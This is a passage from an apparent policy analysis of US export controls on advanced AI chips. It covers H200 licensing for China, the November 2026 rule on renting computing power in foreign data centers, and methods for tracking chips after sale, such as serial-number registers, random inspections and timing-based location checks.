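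The expiry date is the best feature of the arrangement because G42 has to keep BIS satisfied or lose its chip supply. Commerce gave up that kind of leverage over Intel when it released the company's grant early. But the exemption also means that an approved company files no license applications, so BIS loses the records that come with them. The diffusion framework would have let a company like Microsoft place at most 7 percent of its AI computing power in the Emirates and would have required regular inventories.

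### Packages for allies and a withdrawn global rule

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The administration promotes such packages to allies and partners through the American AI Exports Program, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman.

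The program is meant to spread American technology, but packages could also help a compute-management regime. A company that sells only chips may never learn who uses them. If an American company also runs the cloud service, it has customer records that the government could ask for.

The global rule that BIS drafted and then withdrew in March 2026 would have made bargaining a standard part of licensing. The requirements would have depended on the size of the purchase, and foreign buyers who wanted very large numbers of chips would have had to invest in the United States. Scaling the requirements to the purchase makes sense because a university with 500 chips poses less risk than a company with 100,000. It would also have avoided giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allocation. The investment requirement is harder to justify on security grounds, since a buyer's ability to meet it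 would have depended on its wealth, not on how well it guarded its chips.

### Which chips China may buy

After meeting President Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny license applications for such sales. It now reviews them case by case, with no presumption of approval.

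A chip qualifies if it meets two limits:

- TPP below 21,000
- total DRAM bandwidth, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The H200 has the same processor speed as the H100, so its TPP is 15,832. Its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, but Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

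BIS limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. That prevents chipmakers from designing new chips to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did in 2022 with the A800 and H800.

The old presumption of denial still applies to everything else, including exports to Russia and Iran and to Chinese companies that want chips for data centers outside China. BIS would therefore review a Tencent application for H200s in Shenzhen case by case, but would presume denial if Tencent wanted them in Malaysia, even though American officials might find it easier to inspect them there.

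### What the seller must certify

To get case-by-case review, the seller has to certify that it meets a list of conditions and supply evidence for several of them:

1. **American supply.** The sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of the company's advanced chips.
2. **Foundry capacity.** Making the chips will not take production capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
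3. **Volume.** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to American customers, measured in aggregate TPP.
4. **Users.** No military user, weapons program or company on the Entity List will receive the chips or get remote access to them.
5. **Remote customers.** The buyer describes how it checks its customers. The seller gives BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
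6. **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass the weights of models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
7. **Security.** The seller describes how the buyer will physically protect the chips.
8. **Testing.** An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' specifications.

The laboratory test is the easiest of these to trust because it takes place in the United States and the laboratory is not allowed to have a financial stake in any party to the sale. But the test only identifies the chip and can't show where it will end up.

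The foundry condition is hard to apply. TSMC could use much of the same capacity for other advanced chips, so almost any H200 arguably displaces a chip for an American customer unless it comes from existing stock or an idle production line. BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips anyway, so it evidently does not read the condition that strictly.

The remote-access conditions depend most on trust. A Chinese cloud company would have to refuse service to its own country's military because a foreign government told it to, and the American seller would have to take the company's word that it had. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it has far less access to a data center in China than to a seller's records in California. BIS also did not say how it would apply the condition on trained models to published weights. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, and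 if it trained one on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would seem to break the condition.

As written, though, these conditions would give BIS more information than most American export rules do. BIS would know who bought the chips, who the buyer's cloud customers are and some of what happens to the models.

### Working out the 50 percent cap

The cap compares the same chip in both countries:

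maximum TPP for China = 0.5 × TPP shipped to American customers

If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to customers in the United States, it can export at most 500,000 to China. The count covers shipments from the chip's first sale to the date of the application, so years of past sales counted as soon as the rule took effect. If Nvidia ships another 200,000 in the United States, the limit for China rises by 100,000, and it never falls. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

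The cap protects American buyers' share of a particular chip, but it does not keep China's total low. Half a million H200s come to about 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the diffusion framework would have allowed India over three years. The United States stays ahead because American buyers also get the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, which China cannot buy, so its lead depends more on the limit on chip performance than on the cap.

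In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the license records. Sellers had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved chips equal about 6 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute in early 2026.

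To export all of them within the cap, Nvidia and AMD together would need to have shipped about 1.76 million of the same chips in the United States. AMD's share looks especially demanding. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) describes approvals for AMD to export about 75,000 chips each to a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary and DiDi. Those three approvals alone would require AMD to have shipped about 450,000 such chips to American customers. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because sellers report sales figures to BIS, not to the public.

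Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have ties to China's military, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. The January rule bars military users and companies on the Entity List but does not mention the Pentagon's list, so BIS could approve Tencent without breaking its own rule.

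### The 25 percent tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, have a laboratory test them and ship them out again. It pays a 25 percent import tariff when they arrive, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so routing the chips through the country gives the government a legal way to collect its share.

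If customs values an H200 at $25,000, which is a rough guess, the tariff is $6,250. Trump had earlier asked for 15 percent of licensed sales to China, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

The tariff may reduce demand a little by making the chips more expensive, but paying it does not make a buyer any safer. The tariff also gives the government a reason to approve more sales. Chinese officials reportedly feared that the H200 could have hidden vulnerabilities because of the chips' detour through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

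### How many chips reached China

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that sellers had shipped none of the approved chips as of May 11, 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

The Chinese government was now the main obstacle. Its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approved purchases one by one. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the commission made companies keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.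 American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already left American control.

Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, or about 11 percent of the approved total. The revenue may include other Hopper models, so the number of H200s could be lower.

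These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong accounted for the whole $2.4 billion, each would have cost $4,000, about what it costs to rent an H100 for a month at the rate Sastry and colleagues used. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number. Nobody outside the companies and the two governments can say with confidence how many H200s Chinese developers are using.

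On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### What the bargaining achieved

Kessler defended the China policy in January by arguing that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Officials also hoped that access to the H200 would slow China's push to make its own chips. Beijing seems to have taken that possibility seriously, because it limited imports partly to reduce its companies' dependence on American technology. The United States cannot make China buy chips that are meant to keep it dependent.

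Bargaining worked better with the Emirates, which wanted American chips. Washington got security commitments and a promise of investment, and BIS can review G42's conduct in 2027. A fixed cap would have given the Emirates no reason to do more than the minimum. Negotiators can also adjust terms when technology or politics changes, without waiting years for a new regulation.

But once security rules are part of a negotiation, the other side can ask for them to be removed. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them, so that buyers could not avoid the restrictions by using a subsidiary. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule for a year because of trade talks with China (Miller & Chevalier), although the risk from subsidiaries had not changed.

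Unpredictability also drives away some of the customers the United States wants. A government planning a data center for 2029 can't know whether Washington will ask for investment, a security agreement or a political favor, and a Chinese supplier may offer simpler terms.

BIS could keep much of its flexibility while publishing more. It could set the same security terms for everyone, negotiate only quantities, and report each quarter how many chips it approved for each country and how many shipped. In the China case, the public got such figures only because a committee chairman chose to release them.

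### Two bills to limit the president's discretion

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer AI chips to American buyers before sending them to China. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored it, and the Senate passed it in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defense bill, as Eastland reports. BIS's January rule includes a weaker requirement that sellers certify that exports won't delay American orders. BIS can change that rule at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act.

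Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act borrows from the way Congress reviews major arms sales. Under the bill as he introduced it, Commerce would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China, and Congress could block a license with a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted. The notice itself might matter more, because lawmakers would learn about the covered licenses before BIS granted them instead of six months afterward.

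The bill has since become stricter, and in December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to include it in the same annual defense bill as the Chip Security Act. Eastland writes that it would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the ban in an updated draft as permanent. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both houses still had to pass the defense bill.

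Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mainly prevent him or a successor from changing course. The H200 is a generation older, so BIS could keep licensing it under the January rule if the ban starts at Blackwell.

Some of Trump's allies see any such law as an attack on his authority. The activist Laura Loomer argued that the bill would give Congress a veto, which Democrats could use to approve sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions. She is wrong about approving sales, because the bill as introduced would let Congress block a license but not grant one.

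The former congressman who wrote in Townhall has a better objection. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls, and he fears the chip bills would have the same effect. But the 1998 rules also covered sales to allies, so they drove away customers who posed little danger. His example is therefore a stronger argument against worldwide licensing than against a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

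## Controlling rented computing power in foreign data centers

While the US and Chinese governments argued over how many H200s could enter China, Chinese companies could rent newer chips in other countries. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. BIS responded in November 2026 with the remote access rule, which requires a license for data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but it may not have the authority to impose every part of the rule.

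### How renting escaped the controls

Someone in Shanghai who rents an H100 in Malaysia sends code and data over the internet and gets back results, such as the weights of a trained model, while the chip stays in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department considered licensing such services as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it had no authority to do so.

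The October 2023 chip rule covered chips going "to or for" companies from restricted countries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). But it did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian company owned the chip and rented it to the Chinese company.

Data center operators took advantage of the uncertainty. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as data centers there began to serve Chinese customers. Fedasiuk points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI lab has its headquarters there. But traders in Singapore also buy servers and ship them elsewhere, so the figure is a poor measure of how much computing power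 Chinese companies rented, an amount Fedasiuk calls hard to assess.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting, but the rule would not have limited how much they rented. It covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Singaporean cloud company that owned its chips would not have had to comply.

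The diffusion framework would have restricted some training in rented data centers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. On the day it abandoned the framework, BIS also announced new chip guidance in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). One guidance document dealt with chips and cloud services used to train or run models for Chinese companies. According to Kharon, a supplier might need a license if it knew the work was linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Miller & Chevalier explains that BIS also advised sellers to check when a customer was incorporated, ask the data center for a written attestation and judge whether the facility could run the equipment.

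The guidance told sellers to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 8,000 H100s, excluding cooling. It still did not restrict ordinary commercial work, so a data center operator that knew it was training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer did not need to apply for a license.

In May 2026 BIS issued further guidance, this time on foreign subsidiaries. Deciding what to do about independent data centers with Chinese customers was harder.

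### What the remote access rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on November 16, 2026, and published it on November 19, when it took effect. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned four days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Fedasiuk believes the affair made other departments more willing to limit sales to China.

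The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any foreign country if the sender knows the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. A company is from a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Singapore subsidiary of Tencent counts as a Chinese customer.

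For H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center can therefore rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. With Nvidia's newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough to cross it, as are four racks of 72 B300s each.

A Chinese company needs a license to buy even one H100, but under the new section it can rent hundreds without a license. WilmerHale calls the threshold low because it is less than half of the small-order allowance in the diffusion framework, but that allowance was for buyers outside the restricted countries.

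The rule also counts computing power across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources or workloads as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one large cluster among several buildings.

A Chinese company also can't have somebody else rent the chips for it. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts computing power that goes to a customer from another country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in their training or provides models to it. The last condition could cover a lot of ordinary business. If a European developer rents 5,000 H100s and sells access to its model to one client in Shanghai, it's unclear whether BIS would count all 5,000 chips, the few that serve the client, or some number in between.

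BIS will review license applications case by case, but it hasn't said what it will consider. No license exceptions are available unless BIS creates them. Section 744.24 also applies to data centers that American companies run abroad.

### Who has to check the customers

BIS cannot inspect every data center, so it makes chip sellers do some of the checking. A seller must find out how the data center screens its customers and be able to show BIS the results. The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, because BIS expects some Chinese companies to restructure or spin off subsidiaries to avoid the rule.

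An American server maker selling 2,000 H100s to an operator in Norway needs to know how the operator checks its tenants. The operator needs to know who owns each tenant and whether the tenant is doing AI work for a Chinese company. If the operator doesn't have enough information or won't share it, BIS presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use, unless the server maker resolves the problem before shipping.

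That presumption is probably the most effective part of the rule. Without it, a seller could protect itself by asking no questions, because the license requirement depends on what the seller knows. Now an operator that keeps its customers secret will have trouble buying chips.

A data center that starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies needs permission from BIS, even if it bought the chips years earlier. A supplier that ships chips without a license has to tell the buyer about this requirement. Installing the chips in a foreign-made server doesn't avoid these controls, because suppliers who know of a prohibited use can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content.

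Fedasiuk thinks compliance should be a light burden because companies ought to know whom they do business with, and says it "can be as simple as collecting basic know-your-customer information". He is probably right about a data center with a dozen large tenants, but compliance is harder for a cloud company with thousands of customers, some of them resellers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises operators to ask what each customer will use the chips for, ban resale to restricted countries in their contracts, and reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. It also advises banks that lend to data centers to add these checks to their own.

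The checks will miss a company that lies convincingly. A seller can ask for ownership documents, but it usually can't see who is logging in through a tenant's account. BIS sees the documents only if it asks the seller for them.

### The exception for recommender systems

The rule exempts computing power that a data center provides only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos that a user sees. A qualifying system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. Any system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. The supplier must send BIS a report with the customer's name, the amount of computing power the customer gets and a description of the checks the supplier made.

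This spares online retailers and social media companies with Chinese parents, but it also benefits anyone willing to file a false report. The same H100 can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. BIS could ask for the data center's traffic records, which help distinguish the two uses, but a report on the customer's identity doesn't include them.

The rule also seems to contradict itself on whether operators that serve recommender systems need a license. Katten notes that the rule's introduction gives these operators 90 days before they need one, while the regulation itself requires no license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

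### The February deadline

Data centers that already provide "significant" computing power to companies from restricted countries have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Counting from November 19, the deadline is February 17, 2027. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks BIS means anything above the 12 million threshold.

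Legal 500 points out that the rule doesn't say what happens to a data center that applies on time and doesn't hear back by the deadline. A slow review has the same effect as a denial. BIS has already postponed one deadline in 2026 because it needed more time to process applications from chip designers. It could easily fix the gap by letting applicants continue until it decides.

BIS's real power over foreign operators is its ability to restrict their future chip purchases. A Malaysian company with no American staff or assets may not fear a US fine, but it will want to buy new chips in 2027.

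### Three examples

The new section applies above a fixed amount of computing power. BIS also says its 2023 rule covers any data center where a company from a restricted country is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

| Data center | H100s rented to a Chinese company | Aggregate TPP | License required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 5,000 H100s | 1,000 (20%) | 15.8 million | Yes, under section 744.24 |
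| Two linked sites | 400 at each | 12.7 million | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| One site with 700 H100s | 420 (60%) | 6.6 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |

In the first case, 80 percent of the chips serve other customers, but the Chinese company still gets more computing power than the threshold allows. In the second, neither site would exceed the threshold on its own, since 400 H100s have a TPP of only 6.3 million. If the two sites shared no resources or workloads, and the Chinese company used less than half of each, the operator would not need a license.

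The third data center could rent out all its chips without reaching 12 million, so it needs a license only because the Chinese company is its main user. The majority test appears to have no minimum size, so a university spin-off with 16 H100s could fall under it by renting nine of them to a Chinese startup.

The smaller customer might face the stricter review. BIS reviews applications under the new section case by case, but it generally presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy H100-class chips for use outside China. If BIS treats a majority user like a buyer, it would generally presume denial for the company that rents 420 chips but not for the one that rents 1,000.

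Suppose instead that two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s from the 5,000-chip data center. WilmerHale describes adding up the access of all companies the rule covers, which would put the two rentals over the limit. Katten suggests tracking computing power by customer group, which would keep each company under the limit. A careful operator would add the two rentals together until BIS says otherwise.

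The threshold does not limit how much a Chinese company can rent in total. The company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers, or 7,570 in all, as long as it wasn't the main user of any of them. Training one model across all ten would presumably count as connecting them. But the rule seems to allow the company to run a separate experiment in each, or to use them to serve a finished model to customers. A register of large renters, with one entry for each ultimate parent company, would show BIS the total.

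### Licenses for five more countries

A second provision now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever will use them. BIS will consider how well each country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, and it can add more countries. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) says an earlier press report also listed Norway and South Africa, which are not in the published rule.

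Fedasiuk says the four Southeast Asian countries were major hubs for chips being shipped to China or rented to Chinese labs. He finds Brazil harder to explain, but notes that it has a lot of computing power and weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business. The US government also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further license requirements.

Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a license in these five countries if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This is some of the most useful information in the rule for a compute-management regime, because it would let BIS add up how much computing power American companies are installing in Malaysia,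 for example. However, the reports don't list the companies that rent the chips, and BIS gets no regular reports for countries like Norway.

The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicts that the exemption will create a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and much easier access for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. BIS has a security reason to prefer American companies, because it can more easily demand their records and punish them. But American owners can also rent to Chinese customers, so section 744.24 applies to both American and foreign owners.

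The United Arab Emirates is not one of the five new countries, and most buyers there still need a license, with a presumption of approval. Holland & Knight lists the country among those with a new license requirement, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves the treatment the Emirates received in July 2026, but these descriptions differ little in practice. G42 remains exempt for its own purchases, but under the new data center control it would need permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

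### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS faces little legal risk when it requires a license for a new chip shipment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers physical exports, and BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them. Nvidia could not credibly argue that shipping H100s to Malaysia is a service.

The rule is more vulnerable where the chips are already abroad. If a Norwegian data center bought H100s in 2024 and signs a large Chinese customer in 2027, nothing crosses a border. BIS says changing from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as an "in-country transfer", which the 2018 act lets it regulate. To WilmerHale, BIS appears to be expanding its authority here, because it is in effect licensing a service that one foreign company sells to another.

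BIS could reply that it is controlling what the owner does with an American-controlled chip, and that the customer's login is only evidence of that use. This argument is more convincing for chips sold after November 19, because the buyer knew about the restriction when it bought them. The data center with chips from 2024 had only the old guidance, which said selling computing capacity was outside the rules. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift for existing data centers.

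Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced the Remote Access Security Act to settle the question. His reason, according to Global News, was that "physical export controls" did not apply when China used American technology "through the cloud". The House passed the bill, and BIS had lobbied for it, but it had not become law when the rule came out. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

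BIS's published guidance, its support for the bill and the old legal opinion that Fedasiuk describes all suggest that the government doubted it could regulate rented computing power. A company that challenged the rule in court would surely cite all three. Still, supporting the bill doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power without it, because agencies sometimes want Congress to confirm authority they believe they already have.

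If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes with its limits on remote access intact, BIS would have a much stronger legal basis for controlling rented Blackwell-class chips. It would still have to defend its authority over rented H100s.

### Did the older rule always apply?

BIS goes even further on the majority test, saying that the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the chips themselves go to a Chinese company. On this reading, a data center in Malaysia with one dominant Chinese customer may have involved its supplier in a violation long before the remote access rule existed. BIS advises companies in that position to report themselves, though Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

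The word "for" gives BIS a reasonable argument in some cases. If a Chinese company arranged the purchase, chose the chips and booked the whole data center before it opened, it is natural to say that the seller exported the chips for that company. The old guidance about computing services doesn't clearly protect the seller, because the seller was shipping goods.

The argument is much weaker for a data center that opened with a mix of customers and later got 51 percent of its business from a Chinese company. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. BIS's May 2025 guidance is also hard to explain on the new reading. If BIS already required a license whenever a Chinese company was the main user, it would have been odd to leave that out of a long warning about military work.

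BIS could have announced the majority test as a new requirement starting in November 2026. That would have covered future shipments just as well, without threatening companies that had followed its published advice. Penalizing those companies now would also make others less willing to rely on later guidance.

### Data centers in the United States

None of this covers data centers in the United States, because section 744.24 applies only to exports and to transfers within or between foreign countries. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s from a Texas data center without triggering the rule, even though the same contract in Malaysia would need a license.

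The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. This would have created records but set no limits for American providers. The other approach limits foreign data centers but produces few regular records, so a regime meant to find large training runs anywhere would need to combine the two.

### How governments and companies reacted

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests, according to Global Times, a state newspaper. The newspaper also quoted Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, who said the exemption for American companies showed that commercial interests had influenced the rule, and that the United States "can raise costs but not cap China's growth". His point about commercial interests is a fair criticism of the five-country licenses.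 Fedasiuk thinks Beijing would have trouble explaining why it was retaliating, because it has insisted that Chinese labs don't depend on foreign computing power.

Southeast Asian governments were more conciliatory. Singapore said it was studying the rule and talking with American officials about "trusted access" for its companies. It called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

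In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, said new projects could slip by months because lenders won't commit money until they know when the chips will arrive. Data center operators with Chinese customers need permission both to buy chips and to keep serving those customers at scale. Telephone companies and research institutes that want their own chips also need licenses, while those that rent from an American cloud provider will be less affected. This encourages customers to choose American companies, which serves one of Washington's aims, but makes it harder for governments in the region to build their own AI infrastructure.

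Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States. The Tech Portal reports that Chinese AI companies had tried to reserve capacity abroad before the rule came out. Early contracts won't help them much, because the 90-day deadline also applies to existing customers.

Malaysia may do more for a compute-management regime than the rule requires. Its trade ministry said the country would not let itself "be used to get around export controls", and its trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If Malaysia agreed to share those disclosures, American officials could compare them with export records. A data center that reported 2,000 chips but used enough electricity for 5,000 would warrant an inspection.

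## Tracking chips after sale

Malaysia's planned disclosures would not show which chips a data center still has or where any missing ones went. Officials have to track individual chips to find that out. The cheapest way is to keep a register of serial numbers and owners, which inspectors can check against a random sample of chips. Servers can also estimate each chip's location, and chipmakers could build hardware that limits what a chip does. Nvidia resisted tracking in 2025, but in November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers would have to use its tracking software. Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

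### A register of chips and owners

A register would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip, and would be updated at each resale. BIS has no such list. It learns quantities and buyers from license applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these records show total past shipments, not what a data center holds today. Only validated end users have to keep inventory logs. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose researchers also produced the main cost estimates for chip tracking.

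Resales are the hardest sales to track. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few big distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Neither Nvidia nor a server maker is liable for what a reseller does unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. The EAR bind the reseller too, but BIS can rarely inspect a foreign company's records without help from that company's government. A register would therefore need a rule requiring both buyer and seller to report every sale, and countries like Malaysia would have to help enforce it.

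Auditors could start on a smaller scale by tracing a few random chips through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, partly because smugglers can forge the papers. A register is harder to falsify because a false entry has to be consistent with everyone else's. If two data centers report the same serial number, or a chip reported lost turns up at another company, BIS knows which companies to investigate.

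### Checking a random sample

An inspector with a reliable list doesn't need to see every chip:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

Suppose a data center bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 percent. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner sold only 100 chips, the chance falls to 45 percent, and the inspector would have to check about 300 to get back to 95 percent. For a given share of missing chips, the size of the data center hardly matters, so 60 checks would work about as well if 5,000 of 100,000 chips were missing.

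The calculation depends on the inspector recognizing a real chip. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already in China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment runs. The strongest test is to have a chip sign a message with the secret key inside it, which a fake with copied labels cannot do.

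Inspectors also lose much of their advantage if the owner knows when they are coming. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. The criticism is fair, because an owner with a month's warning could borrow chips from another site. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones.

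BIS doesn't have enough staff for visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest live video inspections and accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. On a video call, an auditor would make requests that nobody could prepare for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, to make it harder to substitute an AI-generated feed.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose random returns. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which would check them and send them back. They expect little disruption, because data centers already replace broken chips. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s, the operator replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so a request for 60 would more than double the work. A request for five would be easy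 to meet but would have only a 23 percent chance of exposing an owner that had sold 500 of its 10,000 chips. Random returns look better as an occasional test in a few high-risk countries than as the main form of inspection.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification needs no visit. GPS is the obvious tool, but its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

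1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

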